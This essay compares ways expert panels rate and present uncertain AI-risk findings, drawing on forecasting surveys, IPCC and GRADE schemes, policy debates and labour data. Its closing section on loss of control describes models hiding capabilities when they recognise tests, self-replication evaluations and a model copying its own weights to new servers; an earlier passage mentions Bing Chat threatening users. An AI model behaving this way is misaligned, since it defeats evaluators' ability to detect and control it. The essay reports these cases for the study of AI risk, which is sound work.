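Even this small convergence had little to do with the discussion. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of it either. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the participants to find "cruxes", questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer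 would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

The groups differed more about the longer term. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. The worried participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous capabilities demonstrated. A panel that rates the evidence "limited" because most of it is theoretical therefore partly sides with the sceptics, perhaps without noticing.

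The two groups also agreed on more than their estimates for 2100 suggest. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic and 88% for the median worried participant). The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. They therefore disagreed largely about timing, and a likelihood term for the 2100 question alone would have hidden how much they agreed.

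This study can't show how common either view is, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose people for their opposing views. It also predates most of the current evidence about AI. But it is not unusual for opponents in such projects to keep their original views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had worked with their academic opponents, and only about 34% clearly reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted.

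Most of the short-term questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* will have answers by 2030. The researchers ask whether the side that predicts those answers more accurately will deserve more trust in its forecasts for 2100. It probably will, but only a little, since the groups often agreed about the near future.

In its newer survey, from May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute separates how fast AI will progress from how dangerous it would be. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. Suppose two experts accept both figures and treat these as the only possible scenarios. One gives rapid progress an 80% chance and gets an overall estimate of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%. The other gives it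 a 10% chance and gets 2.8%. Their overall estimates differ by a factor of three, although they agree about the danger in each scenario. An assessment that reported the conditional estimates would show readers that the two experts disagree about how fast AI will progress.

The superforecasters were now slightly more pessimistic than the experts about a smaller disaster. They gave a 70% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the experts gave 62%. Respondents still disagreed about whether early disasters would prompt protective measures before one could kill a tenth of humanity. In the interim report's summary, Bengio had likewise attributed many disagreements about risk to different expectations about what society will do, how well that will work and how fast AI will advance. A panel could therefore learn a lot by asking its members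 about the likely response to a warning event before asking about catastrophe.

### Ways to keep a split visible

Assessment authors have several ways to show that a group is divided. The table applies four of them to the ten experts.

| Method | What readers might see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rating | "Unlikely, low agreement" | Doesn't give the positions |
| IPBES category | "Inconclusive" or "unresolved" | Depends on how many studies exist |
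| Individual judgements | Five at 2%, five at 40% | Doesn't give the reasons |
| Named dissent | "Unlikely", with signed objections | Few people may be willing to sign |

An agreement rating, as in the IPCC's grid, is the easiest option because it takes two words and needs no survey. But "low agreement" may mean two opposed camps or a dozen slightly different opinions, and readers can't tell how large the camps are.

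An agreement rating is most needed when a rating falls in the middle of a scale. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate how vulnerable various groups, such as users and developers, were to each AI risk on a five-point scale. They counted a result as a consensus if 90% of the answers were within one point of the median. The experts reached consensus in 81% of the cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". A middle rating therefore often hides disagreement, and without an agreement rating, a reader would assume that most experts consider the group moderately vulnerable.

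IPBES, the intergovernmental panel that assesses research on biodiversity, uses four categories. "Well established" means much evidence and high agreement, and "established but incomplete" means good agreement based on few studies. "Unresolved" means that several independent studies reach conflicting conclusions. "Inconclusive" means little or no evidence and little agreement, and the guide for authors also describes it as a suggestion or speculation.

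"Unresolved" is a useful term because it shows a layperson that researchers have studied a question but haven't settled it. IPBES stated as fact that managed honey bees and their escaped descendants have changed visits to native plants, then added "(unresolved)" at the end. A reader who skips the brackets will think the question is settled. It would have been safer to write "Studies conflict on whether honey bees have changed visits to native plants."

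The guide also tells authors to avoid "unresolved" where possible by rewording findings in terms of what is known. This makes a summary easier to use but encourages authors to drop disputed questions. Elsewhere the guide tells them to describe controversial views that matter to policy, and not to leave out improbable, high-consequence events for the sake of consensus. Authors under pressure will probably find the advice to avoid "unresolved" easier to follow, since governments approve the summary line by line.

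For AI, the boundary between "unresolved" and "inconclusive" would itself be disputed. Disagreements about catastrophe mostly concern events that have never happened, so a panel would put them under "inconclusive", which is meant to be a neutral category. The worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study would object to having their arguments labelled speculation, while the sceptics might think the label exactly right.

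Publishing each expert's judgement shows disagreement most clearly. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see their peers' answers and reasons between rounds. This can remove disagreement that comes only from misread definitions or hasty answers. Anonymity also protects experts who would hesitate to contradict a senior colleague.

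Readers can still mistake a summary of such judgements for agreement. The 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. This narrow range shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not how closely the experts agreed. It would shrink as more people answered, even if their opinions stayed just as far apart. A plot with one dot per expert avoids this mistake.

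The shape of such a plot depends on who took part. A chart of the participants chosen by Rosenberg and colleagues would show two equal camps, whatever the proportions in the field. This is false balance, which makes a fringe view look as common as a mainstream one. To guard against it, a panel should explain how it chose its experts and report how many hold each view. It should also ask each camp for its reasons, because the number of supporters doesn't show which argument is better.

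A named dissent gives the reasons for a disagreement. The interim report had an advisory panel whose members were nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The report's "Differing views" annex let them record disagreements that remained when the text was nearly final. It contains two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member. In one, he objected that the tone was excessively negative and might leave policymakers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever they did. In the other, he asked for more on AI's effects on society and called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission.

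Neither note disputes the likelihood of a particular risk or the strength of the evidence for it. The contributors wrote in the same report that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major", about AI's capabilities and risks, but very little of that disagreement appeared in the annex. Only members of the advisory panel could add a dissent, which excluded the writers and senior advisers. Signing one also has a downside, especially for someone whose government nominated her, and members may reserve it for matters of tone and scope on which their governments have a position.

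Even so, readers learn more from two short notes than from a statement of broad consensus like the United Nations panel's, because the notes show who objected and to what. A panel could make such an annex more useful by accepting unsigned notes, opening it to everyone who worked on the text, and asking each dissenter to name the disputed finding. It should also print how many contributors support each note, so that readers can tell whether an objection comes from one person or a large minority. Readers can't check whether the writer of an unsigned note has an interest in the matter, but the panel could reduce this problem by stating whether the writer works for an AI company or a government.

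### Whether "experts disagree" is enough

Readers who see only "experts disagree" know not to expect a single answer. That makes the phrase better for the ten experts than "unlikely", which suggests a shared view that none of them holds. But "limited evidence, low agreement" also shows readers that there is no single answer, and it describes the evidence too. Authors can also write "experts disagree" without finding out how large the disagreement is.

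Reasons make the phrase much more useful, even without numbers. After reading the interim report's explanation of why views differ, a minister could ask her officials what they would do after a first serious AI incident. "Low confidence" wouldn't prompt that question. A sentence with both numbers and reasons would be more useful still, for example: "Of ten experts, five put the chance at about 2% and five at about 40%, mainly because they disagree about whether governments would act on early warnings." At 27 words, it would fit in a three-page summary.

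## What a low rating does to decisions

If an AI panel rated its findings with GRADE or the IPCC's scale, most findings about future systems would get low ratings, because nobody can study those systems yet. A minister might then read "low certainty" as "low risk", or as a reason to do nothing until the next report. Reading it as "low risk" is a mistake, because the rating measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger. Whether waiting is a mistake depends on how much harm the delay would do and whether better evidence is likely to arrive.

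### The argument over evidence-based AI policy

American politicians have already used thin evidence as a reason not to regulate AI. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced models, he wrote that the approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from such models. The investor Martin Casado wanted no new rules until people understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems.

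*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes these statements and argues that too high a bar for evidence defeats its own purpose, because much of the evidence will never appear without rules that force disclosure. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also fund or employ many of the researchers who study AI. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a related danger called information capture, in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they supply.

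Some dangers also give little warning. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth in 1986. Someone who knew only about those nine flights should still have put the chance of disaster on the next one at 1 in 11, by the rule for the coin of unknown bias.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but consider it a reason to pass process rules now. Their 15 proposals include registering advanced models with the government, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They answer the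 complaint that this would burden developers by arguing that the largest companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts.

This argument is convincing for inexpensive rules such as registration, but some of the 15 proposals would require more than paperwork. An outside assessment can delay a release. Another proposal is meant to change how companies behave by letting courts compare a company's safety documents with its competitors'. Casper and colleagues argue that process rules usually cost less than substantive ones, but they don't estimate the costs.

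They also print recent statements about AI beside statements by defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels, and invite readers to guess which is which. The statements are strikingly similar, but this shows only that people can misuse a call for more evidence. The tobacco statement dates from 1965, after the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. An official rating of "high certainty" would have made that evidence harder to dismiss. For many AI risks the official rating would be "low", and a lobbyist could quote it when calling for more evidence.

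In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. Casper and colleagues object that five of the seventeen had industry ties that the article didn't disclose. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to check the argument, but they don't refute it.

Supporters of evidence-based policy want governments to speed up the supply of evidence by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, monitoring harm after release and protecting outsiders who probe models in good faith. They don't necessarily want governments to wait in the meantime, and some acknowledge that industries have used evidence-based policy to justify inaction. They also suggest that governments decide in advance what they will do if certain evidence appears. People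 who disagree about when a danger will arrive could then still agree on the response.

This programme overlaps heavily with the 15 proposals, and both Casper and Bommasani belong to the writing group of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The remaining disputes are mostly about costly measures that are hard to reverse, such as a ban on releasing a certain kind of model, and a low rating would matter most in decisions about those measures.

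*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts simulations, adversarial tests and historical experience as evidence, along with observed harm. It also warns that early choices can be hard to undo, as with the internet, where initial technical decisions persisted after risks emerged. This broader definition of evidence would stop people from claiming that there is none, but it wouldn't raise the ratings much, because the IPCC's scale already accepts models and theory, and a simulation of a future system is still indirect evidence.

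### How readers respond to a low label

The most relevant experiments with the public are about health. In autumn 2020, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues showed American adults a graphic about eye protection and COVID-19 (*The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, 2021). It gave the chance of infection or transmission as 16% without eye protection and 5.5% with it. Everyone saw the same figures, but the label for the quality of the evidence varied. The table gives average answers on a 1-to-7 scale from the second of their two trials, which had 1,191 participants.

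| Label | Trust in the information | Perceived effectiveness | Intention to wear eye protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 4.07 | 4.11 | 3.48 |
| None | 4.48 | 4.45 | 3.55 |
| "High" | 4.68 | 4.65 | 3.72 |

Readers who saw "low" trusted the information less and thought eye protection was less effective than readers who saw no label. These effects were small, about a quarter and a fifth of a standard deviation respectively. The differences in intention to use eye protection could be due to chance. But in the first trial, which had 949 participants and no unlabelled version, there was a statistically significant difference in intention between "low" (an average of 3.47) and "high" (3.85).

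So people partly read "low quality" as "small effect", though this isn't always an error. Someone who expected eye protection to do little should stay close to that expectation if the evidence for a large effect is poor. Similarly, a low rating will reassure a minister who assumes that new technology is safe until proven otherwise, but not one who assumes the opposite. The evidence for a safeguard could also be rated low, and a minister who saw low ratings for both the danger and the safeguard might doubt both.

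The unlabelled group is evidence for the opposite worry, that without ratings readers trust speculative claims more because they appear beside well-supported ones. This group's averages for trust and effectiveness were about two thirds of the way from "low" to "high", so Schneider and colleagues' conclusion that people treated unlabelled evidence as if it were high quality is slightly too strong. Still, the result suggests that a reader who finds documented fraud and a forecast about loss of control in the same unrated summary will give the forecast more credit than its authors would.

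Caveats in ordinary prose may not prevent this. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020) asked 1,633 Germans to imagine they had tinnitus and to read about an invented drug. Readers' views of how well the drug worked did not detectably differ between texts saying that studies "show" a benefit and texts saying that they "indicate" one. The type of weakness described, such as a small sample or studies the manufacturer hadn't published, made no detectable difference either.

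Only the number of weaknesses seemed to have an effect. Of the readers who were told about three weaknesses, 47% thought the drug might help, compared with 56% of those told about two. Even this effect may be due to chance, because the version with three weaknesses didn't differ significantly from the version with one.

A blunt label therefore seems to influence readers more than a sentence of explanation does, although the two studies differ in country, subject and measures. If the same is true for AI, the "Evidence gaps" passages in the International AI Safety Report may not change most readers' impressions. Labels probably would, but they would also make some readers underestimate the danger.

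Professionals can handle more detail than a single label provides. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable opinions differ, and how much further study would change the estimate. They gave 223 officials at the US National War College short scenarios, such as a hostage rescue with a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in the building, and varied each part separately. Each part independently affected how the officials judged the decision. The experiment can't show how much any part would matter under the pressure of a real decision.

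Friedman and Zeckhauser also recount a case in which a low rating contributed to a decision not to act. In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden told President George W. Bush that a reactor in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme. But he couldn't find the programme's other parts, so he could make that judgment only "with low confidence". Bush replied that his policy required an imminent threat, which was hard to justify with such a rating, and that he would not strike.

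President George W. Bush wasn't necessarily wrong to wait before acting against the Syrian reactor. Analysts thought it was years from producing weapons-grade material, and they could still learn more about it. In 2011, President Obama approved the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound although one senior official put the chance that he was there at 60% and another at 95%. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider the evidence weaker than in the Syrian case, but the intelligence agencies had run out of ways to improve it, and bin Laden might leave at any time. Neither president could have learned from a bare "low confidence" rating whether waiting was worthwhile.

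### Strong recommendations from weak evidence

GRADE panels rate their recommendations separately from the evidence. According to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, a guide for clinicians, a strong recommendation means all or almost all informed patients would choose the treatment. A weak, or conditional, recommendation means most would but some would not. Guyatt and colleagues advise panels to make conditional recommendations when certainty is low, except in special circumstances.

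MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline writers, describes five such circumstances:

- A treatment might save lives in a life-threatening situation, and its side effects and cost are acceptable.
- The benefit is uncertain but substantial harm is well established, so the panel recommends against the treatment.
- Two options may work equally well, and one is clearly safer or cheaper.
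- Two options are known to work equally well, and one may be more harmful.
- A treatment might cause catastrophic harm, so the panel recommends against it however good the evidence of benefit.

A panel may make a strong recommendation despite a low evidence rating if it would have little to regret should later evidence prove it wrong. For example, the World Health Organization strongly recommended the drug oseltamivir for avian influenza based on indirect evidence from seasonal flu, because avian influenza often kills and there was no good alternative.

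Applied to AI, these rules don't always favour caution. If the "treatment" is the release of a powerful model, a poorly supported risk of catastrophe could justify a strong recommendation against release. If it is a costly restriction with uncertain benefits, the rules point to a strong recommendation against that restriction. A cheap safeguard that might prevent many deaths would get a strong recommendation in favour. The same weak evidence can therefore support opposite advice, depending on which action the panel assesses and what it costs. This fits the distinction Casper and colleagues draw between process and substantive rules, at least where process rules are cheap.

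Medical panels often make strong recommendations despite low certainty evidence. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) examined 202 recommendations in eight Irish national guidelines. Of the 151 strong ones, 96 rested on low or very low certainty evidence or on no studies at all. Half of the guidelines dealt with emergencies, where good trials are scarce, but earlier studies had found that about half of the World Health Organization's strong recommendations also rested on weak evidence.

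None of the Irish guidelines cited the five exceptions. Of the 78 recommendations that had weak evidence, Chong and colleagues could match about seven in ten to an exception, mostly the one for life-threatening situations. They matched none to potential catastrophic harm, the exception that looks most relevant to AI. The panels may also have had good reasons that they didn't write down, but a reader can't tell whether they did or were just in the habit of sounding firm.

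### A poorly known risk and a well-known harm

Suppose AI-assisted fraud costs a country $100 million a year, and good data support the figure. Suppose also that experts estimate, with little evidence, a 1% yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack that would destroy much of the power grid and cause $100 billion in losses. The expected loss from the attack is $1 billion a year (1% of $100 billion), ten times the loss from fraud. Even if the true chance were only 0.1%, the expected loss from the attack would equal the loss from fraud.

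Poor evidence also affects the value of further research. If the 1% is an average, and the true chance is equally likely to be 0.02% or 1.98%, the expected yearly loss is either $20 million or $1.98 billion. A safeguard that would prevent the attack costs $300 million a year, and a one-year study would show which chance is right. After the study, the government would keep the safeguard only if the chance were 1.98%, so its average yearly cost would be ($300 million + $20 million) / 2, or $160 million.

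| Policy | Expected cost in the first year | Expected cost in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Never buy the safeguard | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Wait for the study, then decide | $1,000 million | $160 million |
| Buy the safeguard and keep it | $300 million | $300 million |
| Buy it now and decide again after the study | $300 million | $160 million |

The cheapest policy, excluding the price of the study, is to act and investigate at the same time. The weak evidence is a reason to pay for the study, but not to leave the grid unprotected until it ends. This depends on the government being able to drop the safeguard later. If it couldn't, waiting would cost $700 million more in the first year but save $140 million in each later year, so the two policies would cost the same over six years and waiting would be cheaper over any longer period. Bengio and colleagues describe this risk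 of entrenching poor measures as one side of the evidence dilemma.

The calculation's biggest weakness is that it assumes the 1%. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". If they are right, the calculation has no meaningful probability to use. And if any number is allowed, a speculative danger can outweigh almost everything else. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $10 trillion has the same expected loss as the fraud, and a government can't pay for safeguards against every such danger.

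Officials can partly avoid this by working backwards from the cost. A $300 million safeguard against a $100 billion loss is worth buying if the yearly chance of an attack is above 0.3%, or above 0.6% if the safeguard would prevent only half of such attacks. Officials then only have to judge whether the chance is above that threshold, which is easier than estimating it but still has to be done without much data. A minister who treats "low certainty" as "low risk" has judged the chance to be below the threshold, usually without noticing that this judgement needs evidence too.

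Expected losses also leave out who bears the losses. As Friedman and Zeckhauser note, many people think it wrong for public policy to cause harm without concrete justification, even if the policy would lower expected losses overall. And money is a poor measure of human extinction, or of any other loss that nobody could recover from.

### When a report can't recommend anything

Bengio and colleagues state that the International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. Such a report could adopt GRADE's certainty ratings but not its recommendations. A doctor who sees "strong recommendation, low certainty" knows that the panel wants her to act. A minister reading the report would see only "low certainty", the half more likely to mislead him. Adding "strong" or "conditional" advice would break the rule against recommendations, which presumably makes the report acceptable to governments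 with very different policies.

The IPCC's approach suits an AI panel better because it requires no recommendations. Mastrandrea and colleagues treat risk as a function of probability and consequence, and they ask authors for information on extreme outcomes, especially where effects would be large, long-lasting, widespread or irreversible. An AI panel could print a short description of severity beside each rating, for example "low certainty; could cause thousands of deaths; hard to reverse". Deciding which outcomes are severe enough to include involves value judgments, but so does choosing which topics get a chapter.

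According to PIK, a climate research institute in Potsdam, a study for London's sea-level planning added published estimates of ice melt to the IPCC's range and arrived at an upper limit of 1.9 metres by 2100. That is more than three times the 59 cm at the top of the IPCC's 2007 range. The extra ice melt was poorly understood, but the study still gave planners a worst-case figure they could use to decide how much protection to build. An AI panel could likewise publish a high but credible estimate of the damage and leave the response to governments.

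A panel could also state, without recommending anything, whether further research is likely to change a finding within a year or two and which options might disappear in the meantime. For a poorly understood capability, it might report that a study on current models would take six months and that a developer cannot take back a model after releasing it for download. An official could use those facts to decide whether to wait.

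In their executive summary, Bengio and colleagues hope that a clear understanding of AI risks will let institutions act in proportion to the risks' "severity and likelihood". A certainty rating gives neither, so a panel that added only that rating would leave out what its readers most need. None of the experiments described here tested whether a statement of severity stops people from reading a low rating as reassurance. Researchers could use Schneider's design to test this by showing officials the same AI finding with a low rating, with and without a statement of severity, and asking how large they think the risk is.

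## Three AI findings written under each scheme

To make the schemes easier to compare, this section applies each one to the same three findings from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February. The ratings are this report's own and are illustrative, based on evidence available in early December 2026. No panel has checked them, and each table shows where another rater could reasonably decide differently.

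### Demand for young workers

In their executive summary, Bengio and colleagues write that early evidence shows no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations exposed to AI, "such as writing". (An occupation is exposed if AI can do or help with many of its tasks.) A rater would first have to split this sentence into separate claims. In the section it summarizes, the figures for writing come from freelancers on online platforms, while those for early-career workers come from separate studies of exposed jobs in general. "Shows no effect" is also a stronger claim than "has not detected an effect". According to the French Treasury (DG Trésor) paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), researchers can't yet determine the total effect because too little time has passed and firms still make only modest use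 of AI.

Demand for young workers could also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, so it is better to rate the claim that young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind separately from the claim that AI is a substantial cause.

The most detailed evidence comes from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, which covered between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). There was no comparable gap among experienced workers. The gap among young workers came from weaker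 hiring rather than more departures.

National data support the direction of this result better than its size. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, which is within the survey's margin of error. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ most on education, health and public administration. Changes in how the survey weights its respondents may explain part of that difference.

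Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal, with good reason. When they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 points to 9. The lower figure is better if graduates have had other problems, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may be best at replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. Exposed jobs for young people also boomed during the pandemic. Their relative position rose 13 points until mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30, so the end of the boom explains less than half of the fall. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates, but adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to them barely changes the gap.

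Studies from other countries only partly fit the American pattern. The Danish registry study by Humlum and Vestergaard found no discernible relationship between AI and overall employment. This doesn't contradict the American result, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and overall employment held up in that sample too. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

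Canadian evidence supports the AI explanation less. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found that the Canadian youth labour market had weakened most for teenagers, few of whom presumably do the office work most exposed to AI. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), lists other possible causes of recent trends, including rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States.

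| Judgement | Young workers have fallen behind | AI is a substantial cause | Where another rater could differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE starting level | High, because it describes a trend | Low, because nobody randomised | Start the causal claim at high, then take off two levels for confounding |
| GRADE rating down | One level, because payroll and survey data differ | One level, because countries differ | Treat Canada as a separate case and take nothing off |
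| GRADE rating up | None | None | One level, because the gap is larger in more exposed occupations |
| GRADE certainty | Moderate | Very low | Low for either claim |
| IPCC evidence | Medium | Medium | Limited for the cause, because no study isolates AI |
| IPCC agreement | High | Low | Medium for the cause |
| IPCC confidence | Medium | Low | High for the gap, no rating for the cause |
| Likelihood | None | None | A survey of labour economists could supply one |

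Agreement about the cause is low because economists interpret similar data differently. In the European Central Bank article *AI and the US labour market*, Moder and Pommer (2026) see growing evidence that AI is reducing employment for some groups. The Stanford researchers draw a weaker conclusion.

The finding could then read as follows:

- GRADE-style: "In the United States, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen behind in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022 (moderate certainty). AI is a substantial cause (very low certainty)."
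- IPCC-style: the same two sentences, with "medium confidence" and "low confidence".
- Free prose: "At American firms that use one large payroll company, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and rose about 10% in the others. A national survey shows a much smaller gap up to 2024. AI may have caused part of it, but so may changes in education and the aftermath of the pandemic, and nobody has yet separated these causes."

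There is no likelihood version, because nobody has estimated the probability that AI is a substantial cause. A forecast with a measurable outcome could have one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts predicted what share of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies would have at most a year's experience. The median expert expected the share to stay near 7% until 2040, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023.

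### Six years of progress in two

Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study on faster AI progress, which asked whether AI could advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. METR (2025), which ran the study with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed eight specialists and ten superforecasters, but Bengio and colleagues don't give these sample sizes.

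They also shorten the question. METR asked whether "effective compute" would grow, in some two-year period before 2029, by at least as large a factor as it did in those six years. Effective compute combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power, and its algorithms need half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

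Bengio and colleagues report elsewhere that the computing power used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year and that algorithms become two to six times as efficient each year, so effective compute grows 10- to 30-fold a year. To fit six such years into two, it would have to grow roughly 1,000-fold to 27,000-fold each year. Taken literally, the question also has a deadline that is now close, because the last two-year period ending before 2029 begins in January 2027. The February report's phrase "the next few years" obscures this deadline.

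The summary also omits a difference between two groups of forecasters. Bengio and colleagues write that forecasters' estimates rose to 18% conditional on AI outperforming human researchers on month-long projects. METR's figures show that only the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the specialists' hardly moved, from 20% to 20.5%. A minister who treats that achievement as a warning sign should therefore expect the superforecasters to become more worried, but not the specialists.

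The medians are unreliable because they come from so few people. If the eight specialists were a random sample, there would be a 93% chance that the median of all such specialists lay between their second-lowest and second-highest answers. That range could be very wide, since METR reports that participants differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. The sample also wasn't random, and only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science.

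The forecasts are also more than a year old. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected AI to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher reports raising his probability of a closely related event, AI fully automating AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%.

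Even the order of the two groups may have changed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

| Judgement | Rating | Where another rater could differ |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE certainty | Not rated, because a forecast is an opinion about the evidence | Very low, so that every finding has a grade |
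| IPCC evidence | Limited: one pilot survey | Medium, if measured growth in computing power and tests of AI researchers count |
| IPCC agreement | Low: individual answers were far apart on several questions | Medium, because both groups think it unlikely |
| IPCC confidence | None, only the two summary terms | Low |
| Likelihood | 8–20%, the range between the two medians | None, because the survey is small and old |

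Under GRADE there is nothing to print. The other versions are:

- IPCC-style: "AI progress could become three times as fast before 2029 (limited evidence, low agreement)."
- Likelihood: "There is an 8–20% chance (very unlikely) that AI progress will become three times as fast before 2029. The range runs between the medians of two small groups."
- Free prose: "In a 2025 pilot survey, eight specialists in AI forecasting gave a median chance of 20% that, before 2029, AI would improve as much in two years as it did between 2018 and 2024. Ten skilled general forecasters gave 8%. The groups were too small to represent their fields, and AI has since improved faster than many forecasters expected."

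"Very unlikely" covers both figures on the American intelligence scale, but on the IPCC's scale 20% would be only "unlikely".

None of these versions describes the consequences of such an acceleration, about which the two groups disagreed much more. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in one year. For each event, the specialists' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

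### Whether current systems "lack the capabilities" for loss of control

The February report defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues write in their summary that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". They do not hedge this claim or define "current".

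Evaluators could support such a claim by showing that every current system lacks an ability it would need to escape control. A system would need several abilities at once, such as hiding its behaviour, carrying out long plans and surviving attempts to shut it down. But Bengio and colleagues also write that experts don't agree on which abilities are necessary, or at what level, so evaluators can't be sure which missing ability would be enough to support the claim.

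The tests would also have to be good at finding the ability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has the ability, and that a test would reveal it 90% of the time if it does. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to (0.1 × 0.1)/(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9), or about 1%. Now suppose that a model with the ability has a 50% chance of recognising the test and hiding what it can do. The test would then reveal the ability only 45% of the time, and if it found nothing, there would still be about a 6% chance that the model has the ability. The same summary warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

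The evidence should also cover the strongest systems, including unreleased ones, and many copies working together. The February report's figures on self-replication come from tests of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, both of which had successors by then. The models did well at obtaining computing power, but their results on other steps varied. The report also describes a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied to new servers what it had been told were its own code and weights.

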